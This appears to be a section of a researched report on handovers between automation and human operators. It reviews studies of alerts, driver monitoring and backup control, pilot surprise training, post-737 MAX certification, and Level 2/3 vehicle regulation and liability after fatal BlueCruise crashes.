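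A warning is of little use to an operator whose attention is fixed on something else. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried removing what the operator was staring at, using the ground robot that turns for home when its battery runs low. For half the operators, the video disappeared when the low-battery event began. After 1 second, an explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared in its place for 3 seconds, then stayed on top of the restored video for another 3.

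Of the 12 operators without this countermeasure, 8 kept trying to finish the mission and said they had missed the alerts. All 11 operators with it noticed the low battery, and 10 of them let the robot go. Even with so few people, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.01, Fisher's exact test). But an operator who notices the evidence may still not act on it. The remaining operator knew that the battery was low but believed it had enough power left, and carried on for 50 seconds. This operator may have been playing down the evidence, as someone with cognitive dissonance might, or may have just judged the battery differently.

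The countermeasure also kept the robot stopped for as long as the sequence ran. This gave the operators several seconds without any driving to do, which may explain part of their success. An aircraft can't stop in the same way. At its descent rate, the Strasbourg flight would have descended 385 feet during a 7-second sequence. The experimenters also knew exactly when the conflict would begin, because they caused it.

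*"Automation Surprise" in Aviation* (Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2015) discusses real-time solutions for aircraft. A system that intervenes in the cockpit has to recognise a likely surprise as it happens. The state machines from the previous section could help with known traps. When the MD-88 captain adjusted his climb rate during altitude capture, for example, a computer could have displayed "will not stop at 5,000 feet" without any information about his state of mind. A surprise that nobody had foreseen, such as a false activation of MCAS, would be much harder to catch.

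Air traffic controllers also have to notice changes on crowded screens, but they must be able to see the traffic at all times. Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020), in *Red Alert*, therefore tested a milder interruption, an orange-red flash that covered the whole screen for 300 milliseconds at 15% opacity, so that controllers could still see through it. According to Dehais (2020), the flash shortened the 22 controllers' reaction times and improved detection, even though they were not told about it beforehand. About half of them worked out what it was for and detected 91.7% of the events, so explaining the flash in advance might make it more effective.

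A stronger signal can interfere with the operator's other work. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* reports that two of the designs it tested made controllers worse at their main task, while a simpler animated box caught their attention without doing so. If an intrusive alert were a false alarm, it would interrupt useful work for no benefit.

Cars could use the same idea on their own screens. In San Antonio, the Ford could have blanked its central screen at the second alert until the driver watched the road properly. This would not have worked in Philadelphia, where the driver was probably looking at her phone.

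### Keeping the driver involved

Drivers are more likely to notice a mismatch if they have been watching all along, but experience alone doesn't seem to keep them watching. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes a Level 3 simulator experiment in which drivers trusted the automation less after it failed, though their trust eventually recovered completely. They monitored the automation more only while the failure lasted.

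A driver monitoring system can be stricter about short glances than Ford's attention timer. The system in *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) counted a driver as distracted after she had looked away for 1.5 seconds. To count as attentive again, she had to look at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds, and looking away for another 1.5 seconds reset this total to zero.

The driver in San Antonio would have failed this test. By the time of the second alert, 8 seconds before the crash, he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds. Suppose he then watched the road until the detailed recording began 3 seconds later. He next looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, at the road for 0.4, and at the screen again for 1.6:

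3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4 seconds on the road, then back to zero

He would have counted as distracted until the crash. A continuous alarm from the 8-second mark could have given him enough time to stop, if he had responded to it. But no rule about glances can help if the camera records a glance at a phone as a glance at the road, or if the driver is watching the road and waiting for the car to brake, as happened on the Volvo track.

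When many Level 2 cars detect that the driver is distracted, they eventually hand control back to her. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter compared this with the opposite arrangement, in which the driver steers and the automation takes over when she looks away. Their 31 participants drove in a simulator at 70 km/h and sometimes had to change a CD. They stayed closer to the middle of the lane with the automation as a backup than with no help. Their largest deviations from the middle were also smaller with the backup than when the car handed them the steering as they looked away.

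This result is unsurprising, since a driver who isn't looking at the road can't steer well. A forced handover is also meant to discourage drivers from looking away, but the experiment couldn't test that because participants were told to look at the CD player.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested the reversed arrangement, in which the person drives and the automation serves as backup. At Delft University of Technology, 91 students used a desktop simulator. Some supervised a Level 2 car, some drove with a backup, and some drove without automation, all while doing a memory task on a laptop beside them. During a drive of less than 3 minutes, two stationary obstacles appeared, and the Level 2 automation failed to detect either.

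| | Supervising, hands off the wheel | Supervising, hand on the wheel | Driving with a backup | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles that drivers did not respond to | 12 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 3 of 102 | – |
| Obstacles that drivers hit | – | – | 45 of 102 | 0 of 24 |
| Time classified as distracted | 76% | 74% | 54% | 53% |

Cabrall and colleagues emphasise that supervisors failed to respond to 31% of the obstacles, compared with 3% for drivers with a backup. This supports the idea that people stay more alert when they are driving. But the drivers with a backup hit almost half of the obstacles, while ordinary drivers hit none. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation. Another 18 were due to faults in the experimental system, and in 5 nobody recorded whether the driver had noticed the obstacle. A programming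 error had also doubled the time the driver could look away before the backup started, from 1.5 to 3 seconds.

The reversed arrangement still requires a handover. When the driver looks up from her phone, she has to take control back from the backup, which can also fail. In half of the backup groups, the researchers hid whether the backup was on so that drivers would not rely on it. These drivers hit about as many obstacles as those who could see its status. Hiding the status also deliberately creates a mismatch that the driver doesn't notice, because she thinks she is steering when she isn't.

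The study also shows the drawbacks of false alarms. One version of the backup took over whenever the driver looked away, and it was in control for 56% of the drive. Another took over only if there was also a danger ahead, and it was in control for 17%. Drivers got further along the road with the second version, and when they could see the backup's status, they rated their satisfaction at 6.3 out of 10 instead of 3.9. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the second version didn't make the driving less safe, because drivers didn't spend significantly longer off the road. However, drivers hit 33 of 50 obstacles with the second version, compared with 12 of 52 with the first. These figures are hard to interpret because of the faults and the cars' different speeds, but they don't support the claim that the second version was equally safe.

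Among the Delft students, 11 of the 13 who supervised with a hand on the wheel responded to the first obstacle, compared with 3 of the 13 who had their hands off. By the second obstacle, a minute later, both groups did equally well. On the Volvo track, holding the wheel made no significant difference. The Delft students were also doing another task, so holding the wheel may have reminded them that they were supposed to be driving.

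With shared steering, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, so the driver can feel how the automation is steering and resist if she disagrees. If it always helps, though, she may come to depend on it. Cabrall and colleagues cite an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in which steering support that acted only when needed avoided the complacency that followed continuous support. But the driver gets no information from this kind of support while it is inactive, even if it has failed.

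### Making the takeover unnecessary

The remaining remedies prevent a crash even if the operator fails to respond. Automatic emergency braking is the simplest. In the first Volvo experiment, the car's own braking prevented any crashes. The braking system has to stay on while another system is driving, which it didn't in Uber's test car, and it has to recognise obstacles early enough for the car to stop.

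An automatic braking system must also rarely brake without reason. Suppose a car passes ten signs, bridges and parked vehicles per kilometre and mistakes one in a million for an obstacle. It would brake without reason once every 100,000 kilometres. A driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would experience this only about once in seven years, but a million such cars would do it 150,000 times a year, sometimes with a lorry close behind. Manufacturers can reduce false braking by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes, but the car then misses more real obstacles.

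A car can also steer around an obstacle by itself. *Do you trust me?* reports on drivers who had spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself. Most of them did not intervene when it steered around a hazard that suddenly came into view. A designer would want this if the manoeuvre is correct, but if the car is wrong, the same trust removes the last safeguard. This may have happened in the test by Paula and colleagues, where drivers failed to override false emergency braking.

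A minimal risk manoeuvre covers the case in which the car asks for help and gets none. Suppose it slows gently from 110 km/h, at 2 m/s²:

30.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 15 seconds

30.6² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 234 metres

The car must therefore keep driving safely for another 15 seconds after signalling that it can't handle the situation. If it requested a takeover because a camera failed or the lane markings ended, it needs another way to stay in its lane. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit, so it should try to reach the hard shoulder, which requires even more of the automation. A minimal risk manoeuvre also can't help with a silent failure, because the car doesn't detect the failure and so doesn't begin the manoeuvre.

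A system that never hands over has to manage all of this without a driver. How much more reliable it must be depends on how many failures a driver would have caught. On the Volvo track, 28% of supervising drivers crashed when the car missed an obstacle. If supervisors did no better on the road, a car without a driver would have to miss obstacles about 3.6 times less often to be equally safe (1 ÷ 0.28). If supervisors caught 99% of failures, it would have to fail 100 times less often. The case for removing the driver is therefore strongest where drivers supervise poorly, but poor supervision doesn't make the automation itself more reliable.

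Most of these remedies have changed reaction times, knowledge or decisions, which may or may not reduce crashes. The best evidence on crashes is for automatic braking, which doesn't require the operator to understand anything.

| Remedy | Stage it addresses | Where researchers tested it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the automation's limits | Unnoticed mismatch | Simulator | Better knowledge, more trust and workload; better driving only in fog |
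| Staged warning | Surprise | Simulator | Faster takeovers with gaps of 5 or 7 seconds |
| Request that says what to do | Surprise | Simulator and button-press task | Faster responses |
| Removing the display and explaining | Surprise, perhaps dissonance | Remote control of a real robot | More correct decisions |
| Reminders to watch the road | Unnoticed mismatch | Test track | More time watching the road, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed |
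| Automation as a backup | Unnoticed mismatch | Simulator | Less distraction, but more collisions than in ordinary driving |
| Automatic emergency braking | None, since it works without the operator | Test track and road | No crashes among 30 drivers on the track; lower crash rates on the road, together with warnings |

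## What can training and regulation achieve?

Airlines can train pilots for handovers, and regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft that demands too much of pilots. Most drivers get no training in the automation they supervise, so safe handovers in cars depend more on what regulators require of the car.

### Training pilots for surprise

Pilots practise emergencies throughout their careers, but they usually know which one is coming, so they get little practice in recognising emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study in which Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots a series of emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it does in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies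 arose in ways they had not met before.

That suggests making practice less predictable. Dutch researchers tried this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. They split the pilots into two groups of ten, and both groups practised for about half an hour, in 14 short runs with a failed engine or rudder. One group knew what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each failure several times in a row. The researchers told the other group only that something would go wrong, mixed the failures, and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected.

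Pilots in both groups then flew around an unfamiliar airport. One engine lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the controls could no longer counteract strong thrust on one side, so a pilot had to land fast or use little power. Neither group had practised such a landing.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
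| Average throttle at the critical speed (lower is safer) | 19% | 56% |
| How surprising the failures were (1–5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| How easy they were to understand (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| Time to identify a false airspeed reading, in a separate test | 118 s | 136 s |

The effects are large. The difference in throttle is about 1.3 standard deviations, and four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. The gains clearly carried over to a new situation, but that situation depended on the principle the pilots had practised, the effect of uneven thrust.

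The last row of the table covers a surprise unrelated to thrust, where the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). Varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots more about uneven thrust, rather than making them better at handling surprise in general. With ten pilots in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest general benefit. They also tested the pilots soon after the practice, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain by the time a pilot needed it. Another simulator study compared two ways to practise stalls and found no significant difference in how well pilots performed afterwards.

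European and American regulators now require airlines to train pilots for surprise. The trial suggests airlines should do this partly by varying the failures they already teach, which takes no extra simulator time. However, the regular checks are standardised because regulators want every pilot to face a comparable test, so airlines have a reason to keep practice for those checks predictable too.

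### Certification after the 737 MAX

No training could have prepared the Lion Air crew for MCAS, a function that their manuals left out. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction in four seconds. It had tested the malfunction in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. In September 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess its assumptions with those alarms included. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of checking manufacturers' assumptions about pilots.

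The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS to the FAA, and it called for experts to review the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots.

The most important changes were to the aircraft. Before the 737 MAX could fly passengers again, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors instead of relying on one, activate only once per event, and never move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. With the new MCAS, a crew as slow to find the cause as the one that flew the day before the Lion Air crash would have to counter one nose-down movement instead of a long series of them. The redesign makes safety depend much less on how quickly pilots respond,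 which is safer than replacing the assumed four-second response with a more realistic figure without changing the aircraft.

Congress was less firm about alarms. The 2020 law required any airliner certified more than two years later to have a modern alerting system that helps the crew decide which problem to deal with first. The last two versions of the 737 MAX were not certified in time, and Congress exempted them in 2022 on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. Boeing had argued that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 would be worse off if the alarms differed. The concern is reasonable, since habits from one aircraft can produce false expectations in another, but the same argument would justify keeping an old design forever.

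### What drivers learn and forget

A driver might learn about her car's limits from the manual or a demonstration at the dealership. The manual is a weak source even when it is accurate. According to the Associated Press, Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, complained that carmakers tell drivers only in the manual that some systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles. He also said that many people don't read it from cover to cover. Teaching the limits in a class did not prevent crashes on the Volvo track either.

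Even drivers who have learned a system's limits may forget them. In a 2013 experiment by Beggiato and Krems, 51 people drove a simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beforehand, each read a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control. With experience, the three groups' ideas of the system became more alike, but drivers tended to forget limits they had read about and never encountered. Drivers lost trust when they discovered problems that their description had left out, but not when they had been warned about them. Telling drivers about the limits at the start is therefore useful, but they seem to need reminding within weeks.

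On the road, a driver may go much longer than that without encountering one of the system's limits. Suppose she drives 500 miles a month with the system on and encounters a stationary vehicle in her lane once every 10,000 miles. In the 20 months between encounters, she gets used to not having to brake for one. The NTSB describes the same process in owners, who gradually come to rely on their experience with the car instead of what they read or saw at the dealership.

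Drivers also adapt to the warnings with practice. *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, which Homendy delivered as chair of the NTSB, describes research by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings over time and found gaps in which they could do other things. In another study, which the NTSB cites, drivers of cars that require hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Experienced drivers probably treat such frequent warnings as little more than reminders to touch the wheel.

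Nobody seems to have tested whether regular reminders can maintain an owner's knowledge for years. The pilot trial suggests that drivers would benefit more from experiencing a system's limit than from reading about it again, but a carmaker can't safely have its customers approach stopped vehicles at 70 mph. A short simulator session could provide that experience safely, though few owners would have a reason to attend one.

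### Rules for the handover

UN Regulation 157 governs Level 3 systems on motorways in the countries that apply it, which include most of Europe and Japan but not the United States. It took effect in 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130 km/h in 2023. The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. During those seconds, the car has to keep driving safely and make the warning more insistent. In the manoeuvre itself, it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². If a car at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, it needs:

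36.1 × 10 = 361 metres before it starts to slow down

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres to stop

Ten seconds is generous compared with the average takeover time. If the takeover times of the young drivers in dense traffic were log-normal, as in the earlier illustration, only about 1 in 3,000 would need more than ten seconds. But the drivers in Pipkorn's study needed about 15 seconds before they watched the road normally, so the rule gives nearly everyone time to take the controls, though not necessarily to understand the traffic. The rule also can't help when the system fails without warning.

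UN Regulation 171 has covered "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2 systems, since September 2024. The driver remains responsible throughout. The car must monitor whether she is engaged, warn her with increasing urgency if she is not, and stop if she still doesn't respond. Drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings lose the use of the system for the rest of the journey. Manufacturers may not advertise a system in a way that leads customers to overestimate it. Later amendments allow the car to start some manoeuvres by itself, which gives the driver more to predict.

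Separate European Union rules have required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, a programme that rates new cars for buyers, sets stricter conditions for a top rating. As the NTSB describes them, the car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least 2 seconds. The car must also detect a phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the driver in Philadelphia was probably holding hers.

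Under these conditions, the driver in San Antonio would have had both warnings at least 2 seconds earlier. He may not have reached the 10-second total, however. He looked away for at least 5 seconds before each alert, or at least 10 seconds altogether, but the alerts were 21 seconds apart, and a single 2-second look at the road between them would have reset the count.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is liable for the driving of cars that the government authorises as self-driving. The government plans to bring it fully into force in 2027. While such a car is driving itself, the person at the wheel is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company is responsible for its driving instead. After a takeover request, the immunity lasts for a set transition period, during which the car must keep driving. When the period ends, the person is liable as a driver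 again, even if they have not touched the controls. Each car's authorisation specifies the length of the period. The Act also requires that the car can deal safely with a driver who fails to respond.

The Act gives courts a clear point at which a driver's immunity ends, although she regains awareness of the traffic gradually. A driver who responds after 3 seconds loses her immunity then, when she may still know very little about the cars around her. A slower driver keeps hers until the period ends. The law therefore gives drivers no reason to hurry, which is probably good if the car can cope for the whole period.

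China tightened its rules after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui. In April 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" to advertise Level 2 systems and to stop testing unfinished software on customers. In September 2025, it published a draft of a compulsory safety standard for these systems, which includes driver monitoring and is planned to take effect in 2027. In December 2025, it approved the first two Level 3 models for limited use on certain roads, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing. At those speeds, a car covers far less ground during a handover than at the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows.

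### What the NTSB asked for in April 2026

The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems or for driver monitoring. Consumer Reports and IIHS both rate Level 2 systems, but they have reached different verdicts on some of the same cars. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) wrote to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford on 14 April with six new recommendations. It can investigate and recommend, but it can't make rules. Its three new requests to NHTSA were:

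| Problem in the Ford crashes | What NHTSA should require in new Level 2 cars |
|---|---|
| The recorders stored incomplete data about BlueCruise | A record of whether the system was available and on, what warnings it gave and any faults |
| Ford learned of the crashes weeks later | Automatic notice to the manufacturer of any crash that it has to report |
| The driver monitoring accepted brief glances and could not detect a phone in the line of sight | Monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes a phone from the road and warns in time |

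The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring in the same way, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding more strictly. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that suit what each system can do.

Crash notification looks like the easiest of these to achieve. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford automatically called emergency services, but the data it sent to the manufacturer did not show whether BlueCruise was on. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports uses the two crashes to argue that NHTSA should clarify its reporting rules.

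US regulators have made less progress on recording data about automation. The NTSB first asked for standard data on automation in 2017. In 2024, NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but did not require any data about automation. It planned to consider adding such data, then dropped the plan in 2025. European rules already require new cars to record the state of their safety systems.

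The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July. No reply from NHTSA appears to be public, and Ford has still only promised publicly to consider the recommendations. NHTSA is planning an experiment on driver monitoring with 48 participants, according to the National Law Review. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Feedback on Driver Monitoring System Study Forms* (2026) dates the notice of the experiment to 10 April, four days before the NTSB's letters, so it can't have been a response to them. The experiment is still relevant because it includes systems that track whether the driver looks at hazards as well as where her eyes are pointing.

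NHTSA has also issued a standard for automatic emergency braking that covers situations like the two crashes. The NTSB calculates that the standard would require a car travelling at the 45 mph limit in Philadelphia to stop before reaching the Elantra. At the Ford's actual speed, the car would only have to start braking before the impact. The rule could save lives even if drivers' beliefs about their cars don't change.

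### Who is responsible when the driver does not act?

Manufacturers argue that drivers of Level 2 cars have agreed to watch the road and are at fault for any crash they could have prevented by watching. Ford's systems "do not replace the driver’s attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle", according to a company statement in *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. The best evidence for this view comes from the same two crashes. In each, another driver steered around the stopped vehicle shortly before the Ford hit it, and the NTSB found that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to do the same. One of the Ford drivers was drunk. Drivers also sometimes blame the automation for their own actions, as the pedal data from Katy suggest.

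Ford also points to its record. It told NHTSA that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse, and that of about 2,000 reports from drivers, nine concerned crashes in hands-free mode, according to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford has separately reported 32 crashes to regulators in which its automation may have been on. Three were fatal, and at the time the company counted more than half a billion miles of BlueCruise driving:

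3 ÷ 500 million miles = 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles

American roads overall have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. But motorways, where BlueCruise works hands-free, are safer than other roads, and Ford may not know of every crash. The comparison is therefore too rough to show whether BlueCruise makes driving safer or more dangerous.

Critics reply that people can't reliably do what the manufacturers ask of them. Homendy cites a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when monitoring than when in control. She avoids the lane-centring function in her own car because she knows she would get distracted. If people predictably fail at monitoring, a design that depends on it has a foreseeable fault, as the 737 MAX did when it depended on a four-second response.

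Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Ford. Before launching its own system, Ford tested drivers using General Motors' Super Cruise, and 80% of them missed important cues when the system disengaged, Jacobs reports. A quarter thought the car could steer itself without lane markings. In Ford's tests of its own system in 2019, more than half of the participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct a drift out of the lane. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford says it then improved the displays and the wording of its alerts and has found no sign of confusion since the launch. The early tests show that Ford knew how easily people could misunderstand such a system, though they don't show that today's drivers are equally confused.

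Advertising weakens the claim that the driver was told to watch. At the NTSB's hearing, Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct an orchestra. Ford has given contradictory instructions to any driver who has seen this commercial and read the manual.

Ford also says that BlueCruise is safer than driving unassisted "if drivers pay attention". That may be true, but the dispute is mainly about how many drivers will pay attention after months of uneventful driving. Critics sometimes overstate their case too. On the Volvo track, 55 of the 76 drivers whose cars did not brake avoided the obstacle, so the driver's duty isn't impossible. But the other 21 failed under fairly favourable conditions, and a manufacturer that knows this should not rely on the driver alone when the system misses an obstacle.

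A driver can still be at fault when the design is too. A manufacturer can hardly be expected to make drunk driving safe, and a driver who picks up her phone has made a choice. It is harder to put all the blame on someone whose attention fades because she so rarely has to do anything. The San Antonio driver falls between these cases. He kept looking at a screen despite two alerts, but it was the car's own screen, and in the last 5 seconds the monitoring system counted his brief glances at the road as attention.
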